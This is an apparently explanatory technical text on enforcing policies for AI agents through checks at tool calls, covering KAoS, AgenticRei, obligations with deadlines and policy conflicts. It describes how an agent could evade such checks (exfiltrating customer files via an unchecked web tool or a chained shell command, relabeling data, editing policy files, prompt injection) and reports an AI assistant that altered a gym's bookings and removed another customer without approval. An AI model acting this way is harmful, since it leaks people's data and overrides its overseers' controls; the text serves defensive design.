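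The *enforcement point* intercepts the request before it reaches the email tool and describes the proposed action by its agent, operation and target. The *decision point* checks this description against the policies in force and returns a verdict. The enforcement point then either passes the request to the tool or sends the model a refusal. In this case the prohibition applies, so the message does not leave the firm.

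Older security guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, puts the enforcement point between a user and a resource, such as a file. For agents, the enforcement point moves to the tool call, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The agent in this example may be allowed to read `customers.csv`, so a check on reading wouldn't stop it from emailing the file, but a check on the email tool can.

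Programmers have to write each enforcement point for a particular tool or platform, but one decision point can serve many enforcement points. In the KAoS system that Uszok and colleagues described in 2003, every enforcement point, called an enforcer, used the same query to check whether an action was authorized. Anyone who added a new kind of action had to write only the code to intercept it, describe it, and block or allow it. KAoS also kept a registry of enforcers, and its policy editor offered only actions that had a registered enforcer, so administrators couldn't issue a ban that no software could enforce.

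*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) adds steps around the verdict. The software logs each decision, may ask a person for approval or clean up the call's arguments, and removes sensitive material from the tool's output. Checking the request can't catch that material, because nobody knows what a database search will return until it has run.

### Why the check sits outside the agent

A firm could write its policies into the model's instructions and rely on the model to check itself. A2AS, a security framework for agents, mostly works this way. Joshi and colleagues report that its developers acknowledge a weakness they call "security reasoning drift", in which the model misreads a policy or complies with only part of it. A decision point outside the model instead runs ordinary code, so the same description, policies and recorded history always produce the same verdict. The accountant's email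 may lead the model to send the file, but the decision point never reads the email.

The check also works without any help from the agent or its developer. Tonti, Montanari and colleagues showed how to do this for Java agents in *Automated Generation of Enforcement Mechanisms for Semantically-rich Security Policies*. When a Java program tries to open a file, Java's file library first calls a method named `checkPermission`. The team replaced the component that answers this call with one that describes the attempt in KAoS terms and sends it to KAoS for a decision. If KAoS allows the attempt, the file opens. Otherwise the program receives a security error. The agent's code doesn't have to change, but an administrator has to restart the program with the new component.

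KAoS also had a weaker method. On one DARPA agent platform, developers could bring their agents under the policies by replacing a single reference in their code. Agents whose developers didn't make the change typically got very limited permissions in their dealings with other agents. This method relies on developers' cooperation, whereas the Java method covers any program that runs on the machine.

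### The KAoS guard

In KAoS, the decision point is the guard. Reasoning about an ontology takes time, so KAoS does most of it before any agent acts. When an administrator adds or changes a policy, a directory service "compiles" it into a structure like a hash table, which lets a program find an entry without reading through all of them. Each policy's entry lists the attributes of the controlled action and their acceptable values.

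Compiling also turns abstract actions into ones the application can recognize. Uszok and colleagues describe a policy about publishing weather reports for an application that has only a general "publish" function. The compiled policy applies to "publish" only when the information is a weather report.

The directory service sends each guard the policies for the agents and actions that the guard has registered to cover. A guard can save its policies and reload them later, so it can govern a standalone sensor with no connection to the directory. But a guard without a connection keeps applying its old policies after an administrator changes them.

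The guard checks the description of a proposed action against these entries and applies the highest-ranking permission or prohibition that covers it. If none does, the default mode decides. A refusal sent to an application also identifies the policy that caused it, though Uszok and colleagues note that this disclosure would be undesirable in some secure systems.

In the 2003 version, if a description lacked a value for some attribute, KAoS treated the missing value as matching any prohibition but no permission. If a message had no destination listed, for example, a ban on messages to outsiders would apply to it, but a permission for messages to colleagues would not. This cautious rule covers blank attributes but doesn't help with incomplete ones, such as a list that names only three of four receivers.

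The reported check time of a few milliseconds covers only the guard's own work. Tonti and colleagues timed the whole process for a Java program opening a file, on an ordinary PC of the time, and got 130 milliseconds:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Build a description of the action | 30 ms |
| Exchange messages with KAoS | 90 ms |
| Decide | 10 ms |

Java's built-in file policy took less than 10 milliseconds for the same check, so the richer policies were slower mainly because the program and the guard had to exchange messages.

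### AgenticRei

AgenticRei divides the work in the same way. Its enforcement point intercepts tool calls and also messages from one agent to another. It waits until the agent's software has confirmed that the call has the right format, and then reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource, for example:

(office agent, export, `customers.csv`)

The firm's ban concerns outside recipients, so the enforcement point would also have to attach the recipient to the request, as it does the resource's type. The enforcement point collects any credentials, such as a signed approval from a compliance officer, and discards those from issuers not trusted under the policy.

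The policy engine then returns one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PERMIT | a permission applies and prevails | the tool runs, and any resulting obligations go back to the agent with its output |
| PROHIBIT | a prohibition applies and prevails | the agent receives a message about the violation |
| DEFAULT-DENY | no rule applies, or the engine fails | the agent receives a message about the violation |

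The engine returns DEFAULT-DENY on any error or timeout. Refusal is sensible when the agent is trying to export data or pay somebody, but it can cause harm in other cases. If the engine crashes, for example, an agent with permission to warn the bank about a forgery can't do so until someone restarts it. The engine also returns DEFAULT-DENY when a permission is missing, so an administrator who sees that verdict in the log still has to find out which problem caused it.

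Other designs from 2026 include a third outcome besides allowing or denying an action. The permission check in *Agentao* (2026) can allow a call, deny it or prompt for confirmation, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would send lawful but consequential actions to a person for review. AgenticRei uses credentials to similar effect. For example, its ban on high-value transactions does not apply if the payments agent presents an approval from the treasury authority named in the policy.

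For every decision, AgenticRei records the rule that applied, the time taken, the issuers of any credentials, and a hash of the policy files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If a customer complains in October about an email sent in June, the firm can use the hash to identify the policies in force in June, provided it kept copies of them. Nobody can reconstruct the policies from the hash alone.

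The record is not enough to rerun a decision because it contains the names of attributes but not their values. For example, it might show that a message had a recipient but not who the recipient was. Joshi and colleagues say that to reproduce a decision fully, AgenticRei would have to log the whole request as the engine received it. They also point out that the log isn't tamper-evident. AgenticRei only adds to it, but if somebody else altered an old entry, the log might not show the change.

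In their preliminary measurements, each decision took under 10 milliseconds. The query took less than one millisecond, and communication again took most of the time. They ran the test on one machine, so the measurements don't include network delay between an enforcement point and a remote engine.

AgenticRei's credential checks are only simulated. The prototype checks whether a credential names a trusted issuer, but not whether that issuer signed it, so a forged approval naming a trusted issuer would pass. The 10 milliseconds therefore don't include the time needed to verify signatures. Joshi and colleagues are still connecting AgenticRei to the Microsoft Agent Framework and to A2A, a protocol for messages between agents. The prototype shows that an engine can evaluate such policies quickly, but it has not yet shown that the system works in a real business.

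### A fresh verdict for every call

Software can also check an agent's permissions once, when the agent starts, and reuse the answer. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) warns that if a system evaluates permissions only at startup "rather than at each invocation", an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced this joint guidance on 1 May with the NSA and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

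They illustrate this with an imagined customer-support agent. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company and grants broad access at startup. An attacker later takes over the component. The agent still relies on its stored permissions, so the attacker can reach sensitive account functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A new check on each request would have given the organisation a chance to refuse it.

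The agencies recommend verifying identity and authorization continuously, with a centralised decision point for each request. KAoS guards check every action, but against local copies of the policies, which can be out of date. A central decision point avoids this problem, but when it fails, every agent that depends on it has to stop or act unchecked.

Joshi and colleagues cite the guidance as independent support for their view that policy should be enforced where the agent acts, not in the model's context. The guidance does support enforcing policy where the agent acts. But the agencies also recommend organising the model's instructions into a clear hierarchy, and they advise against relying on any single mechanism, treating the check on each call as one layer among several.

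### Actions that go round the enforcement point

An enforcement point can guarantee that an agent takes no forbidden action only if:

- every consequential action passes through it
- its description of the action matches what the action will do
- the agent can't alter the policies.

A firm can easily fail the first of these conditions without noticing. Suppose it puts its enforcement point in a gateway, a program that handles all traffic between the agent and its tool servers. If the software that runs the agent also has a built-in tool for fetching web pages, calls to that tool bypass the gateway, and the agent could send customer data out as part of a web address. *guardscope* (2026) lists 15 paths by which a model's decision can reach the outside world, and eight arrangements of enforcement points. It classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. Prevention is often the simplest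 remedy, since a firm that removes the web tool no longer has to check it.

The Java method also has gaps, because it covers only the actions that the virtual machine checks, such as opening a file or a network connection. If an agent changes a customer's credit limit inside a running program, Java may not check the change. As Tonti and colleagues explain, the program's developers would have to add a call to the security component at that point. Somebody would also have to describe the new action in the ontology.

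### Descriptions that don't match the action

The decision point never sees the action itself. For an action *a*, it calculates

verdict = decide(describe(*a*), policies)

so even a perfect set of policies gives the wrong answer if the description is wrong.

This is a minor risk with a narrow tool. A call to "send email" has a recipient, a subject and perhaps an attachment, and the enforcement point can read all of them. A command line is much harder to describe, because one call can do almost anything that the computer can do. Take this command:

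`zip out.zip customers.csv && scp out.zip partner:/in && rm customers.csv`

An office agent runs a command that compresses the customer file, copies it to another company's computer and deletes the original. If the enforcement point describes the call as (office agent, run command, office computer), a permission to run commands covers all three effects, and the enforcement point does not apply the ban on sending customer records.

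If the enforcement point only searches the text of each command for forbidden operations, it can miss those inside a script. The command `python tidy.py` names the script but doesn't show what it does, and the agent may have written the script a minute earlier with a permitted call to a text editor.

The firm could replace the command line with narrow tools, but it would lose most of what makes the command line useful. It could also add a second enforcement point that applies while a command runs. *Agentao* does this with a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and other resources a command can reach. This works without analyzing `tidy.py` in advance, because the sandbox applies its limits when the script tries to open a file or make a connection.

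According to *guardscope*, monitoring in the core of the operating system observes nearly every action of an agent's programs but doesn't record the content. Such a monitor might detect a connection to the partner's computer but not whether the agent sent a customer list. A check in the email tool can inspect the full message, but it covers only what goes by email. A firm that gives its agent a command line probably needs checks in both the operating system and the agent's tools.

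Some descriptions also need facts that aren't in the call. *ActGov* (2026) builds a record of the context before it applies its rules, and uses a language model to fill in certain entries, such as where a parameter came from. The model works in isolation and doesn't decide whether the action goes ahead. But if it labels a stranger's address as one the user supplied, ActGov will apply its rules correctly to false information.

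### Agents that can change the rules

The agencies advise organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges and to keep them in environments where they can't write to the logs. A command line also makes this harder. An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the policy files if they are on the same computer. It might also be able to stop the policy engine, though with AgenticRei this would only cause its requests to be refused.

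The agent may also be able to change the facts that a policy depends on. Suppose the ban covers files labeled "customer data" and the agent has permission to tidy up file labels. It can relabel `customers.csv` as "marketing" and then send it, and both calls comply with the rules. Group membership lists and records of past actions need the same protection from the agent as the ontology.

### What the check leaves undefended

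Joshi and colleagues limit their claim to actions that violate a policy. These may result from faulty reasoning, deliberate misuse or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. If the accountant's email was such an attack and the three conditions hold, the enforcement point still blocks the customer list. But AgenticRei doesn't protect the agent's reasoning. Joshi and colleagues compare it to access control in an operating system, which can't stop a user from being tricked into running a malicious program but limits what the program can do.

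An attacker can therefore still exploit anything the agent is permitted to do. If the agent may pay invoices under £500, a convincing forged invoice for £450 gets a PERMIT. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an update agent with broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group.

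A better policy would have given the agent write access only to the software it updates, or made the permission depend on who was asking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further and gives the decision point the origin of each instruction, so that a policy can treat an instruction from the user differently from one the agent found in a document.

In August, following a report by ABC News, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a case in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe and removed another customer from a waiting list. No attacker was involved. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo the removal. A ban on changing other customers' bookings would have protected the person on the list if someone had thought to write it and the booking system had enforced it.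 The ban would not have corrected the assistant's idea of what the user wanted, and the assistant might have looked for another way to get the class.

Some mistakes never reach an enforcement point. If the agent misreads an invoice and tells the clerk in its reply that the firm owes £900 instead of £90, it hasn't called a tool, so there is no request to intercept.

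## How can an agent be held to an obligation?

An enforcement point can refuse a forbidden tool call, but it can't make an agent send a message that the agent never tries to send. Suppose the bank rejects an £800 payment at 10 a.m., and the small firm's agent must tell the accounts clerk by 2 p.m. If the agent spends the day sorting post instead, every request that reaches the enforcement point is permitted, so nothing is refused and the clerk isn't told.

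### Safety and liveness

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what software can enforce if it only observes a program's steps and stops the program before a step that would break a policy. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. An execution that breaks a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Write σ for an execution, σ[..i] for its first i steps and P for the set of acceptable executions. P is a safety property if

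σ ∉ P → there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P

The ban on sending out customer records has this form. Once the agent has sent the file, no later action can make the execution acceptable, so the monitor has to stop the agent just before sending it.

A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. "The agent must tell the clerk about the failed payment", with no deadline, is a liveness property. However long the agent has waited, it could still tell the clerk later, so a monitor can never establish that the agent has broken the rule.

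In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing. *Event Systems and Access Control* also considers treating a duty to do one thing as a ban on doing anything else, but treats obligations as liveness properties instead. Such a ban would also work badly for an office agent, because two duties pending at the same time would each forbid the other.

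### What a deadline adds

A deadline turns the duty into a safety property. If the agent has four hours to tell the clerk and hasn't done so by 2 p.m., it is in breach, even if it sends the message at 3 p.m. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the notation O(α < ρ < δ) for such duties, which means that once α has happened, ρ must happen before δ. Here α is the bank's rejection, ρ is the message to the clerk and δ is 2 p.m.

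If an obligation has a deadline, a monitor with a clock can detect a breach but can't prevent one. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but the monitor would have to stop time to enforce it. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it reaches the limit, although the person waiting still doesn't get the resource.

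Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, added this limit to the theory. They distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock, and compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- After a request, the system must deliver within three time units.

A monitor can enforce the login rule by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. For the delivery rule, suppose that a request arrives and the clock ticks three times. The system still complies, because it can still deliver before the next tick. If the clock ticks again first, the system has broken the rule without taking any action that the monitor could have refused.

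### Software that performs the duty

The monitors described so far can only stop a system. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, describe an enforcer that can also make the system act. It distinguishes actions it can cause, actions it can suppress and actions it can only observe. One of their examples comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. When a user asks a company to delete some data, the company must do so within 30 days:

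□ (deletion_request(c, d, u) → ♢[0,30] delete(c, d, u))

The box means "at all times", the diamond means "at some time in the next 30 days", and c, d and u stand for the category, the data and the user. The enforcer waits for the system to delete the data. If the system hasn't done so just before the deadline, the enforcer orders the deletion. An earlier design, *In the Nick of Time* (2016), also derives the necessary actions from the policy, so nobody has to write a separate remedy for each duty.

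The enforcer has to receive events in the right order and react in time. Hublet and colleagues require the interval *t* between clock ticks to satisfy

t > δ_S + 2δ_S↔E + δ_E

where δ_S is the time the system needs to report its actions and carry out commands, δ_S↔E is the time a message takes in one direction, and δ_E is the time the enforcer needs to decide. This is easy to satisfy when deadlines run to hours or days. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, later built a faster tool, EnfGuard. It keeps a queue of outstanding duties, checks whether new events fulfil any of them, and performs a duty when its deadline is at risk. In their tests it kept up with rates of 1,000 to 10,000 events per second, far more than one office agent would generate.

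It is harder to ensure that the enforcer can cause the action at all. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) write in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* that an enforcer can usually cause deletion, provided that the system gives it a way to delete particular items. The enforcer must also be able to fill in the details of the action from events it has already recorded. It could tell the clerk which payment failed and when, because both facts are in the log, but it couldn't negotiate a new payment date with the supplier.

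If ordinary code can fully perform a duty, the firm may as well automate it from the start. The duties worth giving to a language model are mostly those that require judgement, and these are the ones an enforcer is least able to take over.

### Other responses to an unmet duty

The firm can block the agent's other actions, for example by refusing new payments until the clerk has heard about the failed one. "No payments while a report is overdue" is an ordinary prohibition with a condition, so an enforcement point can guarantee it. The software can also restate the duty to the model when it refuses a payment. But the block doesn't deliver the report, and if it is too broad, it may stop the agent from sending the report.

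The firm can also reassign the duty to another agent or a person. The new actor needs permission, the ability to do the job and enough time before the deadline. Bradshaw and colleagues add that reassigning duties takes extra effort, because the parties have to communicate and coordinate.

Escalation means alerting someone who can intervene, so the alarm should come before the deadline. If the agent must act by 2 p.m., an alarm at 1:30 p.m. gives a manager half an hour to prevent a breach.

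### The life of an obligation

An obligation policy is a general rule, and each trigger creates a separate duty under it. If ten payments fail in a morning, the agent has ten duties, each with its own deadline.

Some formal definitions have trouble with overlapping deadlines. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) defines a duty through the violation that will occur if the agent hasn't acted by the deadline. The definition also requires that no new violation of the same norm can occur before that deadline, so it can't represent two deadlines under one norm at once. Under this definition, a tenant has no obligation to pay June's rent until the earlier rent deadline has passed. A payments agent may owe several reports at the same time, so its policy system needs a separate record for each.

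The stages below use the payment that the bank rejected at 10 a.m.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | the event that creates the duty occurs | the bank rejects the payment |
| Issued | the system records the duty and informs the agent | the record names the agent, the clerk, the payment and the 2 p.m. deadline |
| Pending | the agent has yet to act and still has time | it is 11 a.m. |
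| Discharged | the agent performs the duty and the system has evidence of it | the clerk's system confirms the message at 11:30 a.m. |
| Waived | a waiver releases the agent | the manager already knows and cancels the duty |
| Expired | the duty ends, by its own terms, without fulfilment or breach | the firm's rule ends the duty if the payment goes through, and at noon it does |
| Violated | the deadline passes with the duty unmet | it is 2 p.m. and the clerk has heard nothing |

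A duty can be triggered without being recorded. If the bank's rejection arrives in a mailbox that no software reads, the agent has a duty under the policy, but nobody issues it and no alarm will sound. A waiver can prevent a duty from arising, as a standing waiver for payments under five pounds does, or cancel one that is already pending, as the manager's decision does.

A duty can remain in force after the agent violates it, since the clerk probably still wants to know at 3 p.m. The system should therefore record both the missed deadline and whether the agent still has to act. The policy's author also has to decide whether repealing the policy also cancels pending duties.

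Developers can plug optional components for several of these stages into the KAoS guard. Uszok and colleagues describe an Obligation Action Instantiator, which helps fill in the details of the required action, and an Obligation Monitor, which checks whether actors fulfil their duties and notifies the responsible people of any violations it detects. An Obligation Redirector passes a duty to another actor.

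An application can also ask the guard for a list of an actor's duties in order of importance. If an outside event creates a duty for another actor, KAoS tries to find that actor and forward the duty. The application needs code that can interpret the description of the required action. A language model can read the duty in plain English, which removes the need for this code but makes it less certain that the agent will act on the duty.

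### Duties attached to permissions

AgenticRei can attach a duty to a permission. In one example from Joshi and colleagues, an agent may install software on a managed computer but must notify the chief information security officer. When the agent asks to install something, AgenticRei registers the duty, allows the installation and adds the text of the duty to the tool's output. If the agent misses the duty's deadline, an alarm goes off.

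Joshi and colleagues claim only that AgenticRei always issues the duty, whatever the model does. Whether the agent discharges it depends on the agent's behavior, which the system monitors through deadlines and later audits. They are working on automating more of the enforcement.

They also write that the agent may install the software only if it accepts the duty to notify. However, the process they describe has no step where the agent accepts this duty. The agent is told of the duty only when it receives the result of the installation, so an agent that can't reach the CISO will already have installed the software.

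A firm can avoid this by requiring the notification before the installation. The enforcement point then refuses to install anything without a record of the notification, so the duty becomes, in effect, a condition on a permission. If the notification is due after the installation, the enforcement point has nothing left to withhold. The CISO then finds out only if the agent sends the notification or a monitor detects that it hasn't.

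Hublet and colleagues call rules that depend on past and present behavior "provisions" and rules that depend on future behavior "obligations". For example, a requirement for consent before a company uses someone's data is a provision. Rei's code uses `provision` differently, for the link between a permission and a later duty.

Some duties can't be moved ahead of the action. The agent can't report whether an installation worked before carrying it out, or report a failed payment before the bank rejects it. For installations, the firm could split the duty, so that the agent announces each installation beforehand, reports the result afterwards and can't start another until that report has arrived.

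### The payments example

The longest example by Joshi and colleagues combines a prohibition, a permission, an obligation and a waiver. A payments agent must not make high-value payments by itself, but it may make them with approval from the treasury. If a permitted payment exceeds the regulatory reporting threshold, the agent must file a Currency Transaction Report with FinCEN. A payment to an exempt counterparty doesn't need a report.

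The printed rules amount to this:

- **Prohibition:** the agent may not make a high-value payment.
- **Permission:** the agent may make a payment if it presents treasury approval.
- **Obligation, attached to the permission:** the agent must file a report with FinCEN.
- **Waiver:** the agent need not file if the counterparty is an exempt person.
- **Default:** anything without a permission is forbidden.

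Priority rules place the permission above the prohibition and the waiver above the obligation. The engine refuses a high-value payment that lacks approval. If the payment is approved, it goes ahead and the agent has to file a report, unless the counterparty is exempt. The rules match the description in these cases but differ from it in others.

| Payment | Treasury approval | As described | Under the printed rules |
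|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | allowed, by implication | refused |
| Ordinary | yes | allowed; report if over the threshold | allowed; report required |
| High-value | no | refused | refused |
| High-value | yes | allowed; report if over the threshold | allowed; report required |
| High-value, exempt counterparty | yes | allowed; no report | allowed; no report |

**The reporting threshold is missing.** The duty to report comes with the permission, whose only condition is treasury approval, so even an approved payment of $50 would require a report. If the intended threshold were $10,000 and another policy let the agent pay up to $50,000 without approval, a $20,000 payment under that policy would exceed the threshold but create no duty to report.

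The policy's only permission to pay requires treasury approval, so the default blocks every payment without it. On its own, the policy makes the agent seek approval even for an ordinary payment, such as a $5 invoice. The prohibition on high-value payments then has little effect, because the default already blocks unapproved ones.

**Treasury approval is a permission that overrides a ban, not a waiver.** The agent has no duty here to waive. The printed rules handle this correctly, but Joshi and colleagues write that approval provides a "dispensation", the Rei term for a waiver. The rule for exempt counterparties is a real dispensation, and a comment in the code describes it as a waiver and not an override.

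The rules also contain no permission to file a report. Unless another policy supplies one, the default blocks the filing, and the agent is stuck like the small firm's agent with its duty to warn the bank. The waiver tests whether somebody is an exempt person, but not whether that person is the recipient of the payment. The software around the engine would have to make that connection.

Joshi and colleagues deliberately kept the example small, and a few more rules would repair it. But a policy engine applies the rules as written, and these mistakes are hard to spot because the names and comments in the code describe what its writers intended. For example, the permission `Perm_ApprovedHighValue` doesn't require the payment to be high-value.

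### Evidence of discharge

A policy system needs evidence that the agent performed a duty before it marks the duty as discharged. The agent's own statement that it sent a message is weak evidence, since a language model can generate that statement without sending anything. A log entry from the email tool is better evidence because ordinary code writes it. But if the tool logs "clerk notified" when it places the message in a queue, and the mail server then fails, the system will mark the duty as discharged even though the clerk has not been notified.

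*Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, by Hublet, Basin and colleagues, makes developers responsible for ensuring that a system's actions report the right events. For the email tool, developers must decide whether the clerk counts as notified when the message is sent, delivered or opened.

A receipt from the other party doesn't depend on the agent or its tools. Joshi and colleagues propose using Verifiable Credentials, a web standard for digitally signed statements, and are still building the method. The CISO's system would sign a statement that it had received the notification, and AgenticRei would store the signed statement with the obligation. A single query could then list every obligation issued in a month with its deadline and receipt. For the payments agent, FinCEN's filing receipt would be the receipt stored. The method also works between organisations, provided they share a root of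 cryptographic trust.

A receipt has to identify the duty it discharges, or a receipt for one report could close every open duty to report. Even then, it shows only that the recipient accepted a submission. If the agent reports a payment of $80,000 as $18,000, FinCEN's receipt can be genuine even though the report is false. Checking the report's accuracy requires comparing it with the payment record. Ordinary code can do this for an amount but not for a written explanation.

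A missing receipt doesn't prove neglect, because the agent may have filed on time and the receipt may have been lost. Uszok and colleagues therefore write that the KAoS monitor notifies people of "perceived violations". A firm that automatically blocks an agent's payments whenever a receipt is missing will sometimes punish an agent that filed on time.

### Duties that arise from a breach

Firms often have rules for what an agent must do once it has broken another rule. Philosophers call these *contrary-to-duty obligations*, and standard deontic logic handles them badly. Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with a puzzle about a man and his neighbours:

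1. The man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The four statements seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Write *g* for "he goes" and *t* for "he tells them". The usual translation is:

1. O*g*
2. O(*g* → *t*)
3. ¬*g* → O¬*t*
4. ¬*g*

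Lines 1 and 2 imply that he ought to tell them (O*t*), while lines 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to (O¬*t*). Standard deontic logic doesn't allow both. Rewriting line 2 as *g* → O*t* removes the contradiction. But the new line follows from line 4 alone, because a conditional with a false first half counts as true, so the advice to tell the neighbours would add nothing.

A policy system can represent such duties by using the violation as a trigger. Suppose the small firm gives its agent these rules:

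- **Payment:** the agent must pay the supplier by the end of 30 June.
- **Notice:** when the agent has paid, it must tell the supplier within a day that the money is on its way.
- **Apology:** when the agent violates the payment rule, it must apologise by 2 July, and it must not tell the supplier that the money is on its way.

If the agent pays on 28 June, it must send the supplier a notice. If 30 June ends without a payment, it must apologize and must not send the notice. These duties never conflict, because the duty to send the notice arises only after payment. The notice rule may have no effect this month, but unlike Chisholm's rewritten line, it isn't redundant, because it still applies to the next invoice.

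The contradiction can return if the agent pays late. A payment on 3 July triggers the duty to send the notice, while the ban from the apology rule may still be in force. The firm therefore has to end that ban when the agent pays.

The duty to apologise must also depend on the agent violating its duty to pay, not just on its not having paid yet. "If the agent hasn't paid, it must apologise" would make the agent apologise on 1 June for a bill due on 30 June. A contrary-to-duty rule of this kind therefore needs a deadline on the original duty, because without one the agent never violates that duty and never owes the apology.

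The agent may also neglect the apology. The firm can add a further duty for that case, but the agent can neglect every duty it is given. Eventually the firm needs a response that doesn't rely on the agent, such as a block on its other payments or an alert that ordinary code sends to the clerk.

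## What happens when policies conflict?

In January the owner of the small firm forbids its agents to send customer records outside. In June the office manager permits the invoice agent to send the accountant any file she asks for. Nobody notices a problem until the accountant asks for the customer list. The agent is then both permitted and forbidden to send it, but the decision point has to return a single verdict.

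### Three conflicts of modality

A policy's modality is whether it permits an action, forbids it, requires it or waives the requirement. According to Uszok and colleagues, the 2003 version of KAoS could detect three types of conflict between modalities.

| Conflict | Policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and forbidden | A+ and A− | The invoice agent may send the accountant any file, but no agent may send customer records outside. |
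| Required and waived | O+ and O− | The agent must report every failed payment, but need not report those under £5. |
| Required and forbidden | O+ and A− | The agent must warn the bank about forgeries, but no agent may write to the bank. |

The four kinds of policy form six pairs, three of which do not conflict. An agent can be permitted to do something whether or not it is obliged to do it. It can also be prohibited from doing something it is not obliged to do.

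Moffett and Sloman consider a conflict between a permission and a prohibition very serious, because an automated system that has no way to choose between them could deadlock.

Many conflicts are deliberate. A waiver always conflicts with the obligation it limits, as does an exception with the ban it modifies. Lupu and Sloman (1997), in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, argue that preventing policies from overlapping is neither possible nor desirable. They look for ways to ignore overlaps that a precedence rule already settles, so that people have fewer conflicts to resolve by hand.

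### Finding conflicts in advance

KAoS reports a conflict when two policies have opposing types and at least one possible action could belong to both of the action classes they control. The classes have to overlap in every respect. For example, a permission for the invoice agent to email the accountant doesn't conflict with a ban on the calendar agent doing so, because no action has both agents as its actor.

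The ontology lets KAoS compare policies written at different levels of detail. For example, it can find the conflict between a hospital's ban on reading protected health information and a research agent's permission to read genetic test results, if the ontology classifies those results as protected health information.

Gaps in the ontology can also cause false alarms. If the ontology doesn't state that contractors are not employees, an OWL reasoner can't rule out a person who is both. A system that reports a conflict whenever it can't prove two classes disjoint will then report one between a permission for employees and a prohibition for contractors.

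This method misses some dangerous combinations of policies. Moffett and Sloman give the example of a rule that the same person must not both enter a payment and sign the cheque. If one policy permits the accounts supervisor to enter payments and another permits her to sign cheques, the method finds no conflict because both policies are permissions. Software can detect the problem only if somebody lists entering and signing as a forbidden combination. A firm that lets one agent both add new suppliers and pay them needs a similar list.

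### Conflicts that depend on facts outside the policies

Some policies compare attributes of the same action, such as the user's department and the printer's. The class reasoner in KAoS ignores these comparisons, so, as Uszok and colleagues explain, KAoS has to check separately whether they keep two policies apart. Take these two:

- Employees may print on their own department's printers.
- Employees may not print on another department's printers.

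The comparisons prevent any print job from falling under both policies. If they are left out, both policies cover all printing by employees, and the reasoner finds an overlap.

If the ban were instead "Employees may not print in a building other than the one where they work," it would conflict with the permission only if some department has a printer in one building and an employee in another. Nobody can tell from the policies alone whether this is the case, and the answer may change when an employee moves to another building. The decision point can find the conflict when somebody sends a print job, because it then has the values for that user and printer.

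Existing policies can also come into conflict without anyone editing them, for example when an agent joins a second group whose policies contradict those of its first. KAoS therefore repeats its analysis when an actor's status changes, such as when an agent joins a new domain or moves to another computer.

Two obligations can conflict even though they have the same modality and apply to different things. Kempter and Danciu, in *Generic policy conflict handling using a priori models*, describe one policy that switches on a company's terminals at 8 a.m. and another that takes a server offline at 8 a.m. for an update. The terminals need this server to start up. Neither policy mentions the dependency, so software needs a model of the equipment to find the conflict. The model contains a rule that must always hold:

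terminal enabled → server enabled

Enabling the terminal and disabling the server breaks the rule in either order. Disabling both breaks the rule only if the server is disabled first, because the terminal then briefly runs without the server.

Putting the actions in the right order can sometimes satisfy both duties. In another of their examples, one policy requires shutting down a shop's terminals at closing time, and another requires installing security patches on them at the same moment. An administrator would install the patches and then shut down the terminals, so neither policy has to take precedence.

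### Trimming the lower-ranked policy

The 2003 version of KAoS resolved conflicts of modality by rewriting policies, in five steps:

1. KAoS loads the ontologies and policies into a theorem prover, a program that draws logical conclusions from them.
2. It sorts the policies by precedence.
3. Starting at the top of the list, it compares each policy with every policy below it and looks for conflicts.
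4. When it finds one, it removes the lower-ranked policy and tries to replace it with new policies that differ from it only as much as necessary. If the two policies rank equally, KAoS may ask a user to choose.
5. The new policies inherit the rank and update time of the one they replace. KAoS keeps a pointer to the original so that it can restore it if the other policies change.

A larger priority number and a more recent update both raised a policy's precedence. Uszok and colleagues don't explain which factor counts for more when the policy with the larger number was updated less recently.

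They call the rewriting in step 4 *harmonization*. It treats a policy as a set of combinations. Let the lower-ranked policy P1 cover every combination of values from the sets A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, and let the higher-ranked policy P2 do the same for B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ. A₁ and B₁ might contain agents, A₂ and B₂ actions, and A₃ and B₃ destinations. KAoS replaces P1 with up to *n* policies, and the *k*th of these is

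(A₁ ∩ B₁) × … × (Aₖ₋₁ ∩ Bₖ₋₁) × (Aₖ \ Bₖ) × Aₖ₊₁ × … × Aₙ

Here ∩ means the values two sets share, and Aₖ \ Bₖ means the values in Aₖ that are not in Bₖ. Each new policy therefore lies inside P2 in every dimension before *k*, lies outside it in dimension *k*, and keeps the full range of P1 in the remaining dimensions. Any case that P1 covers and P2 doesn't has one dimension where it first falls outside P2, so it belongs to exactly one of the new policies.

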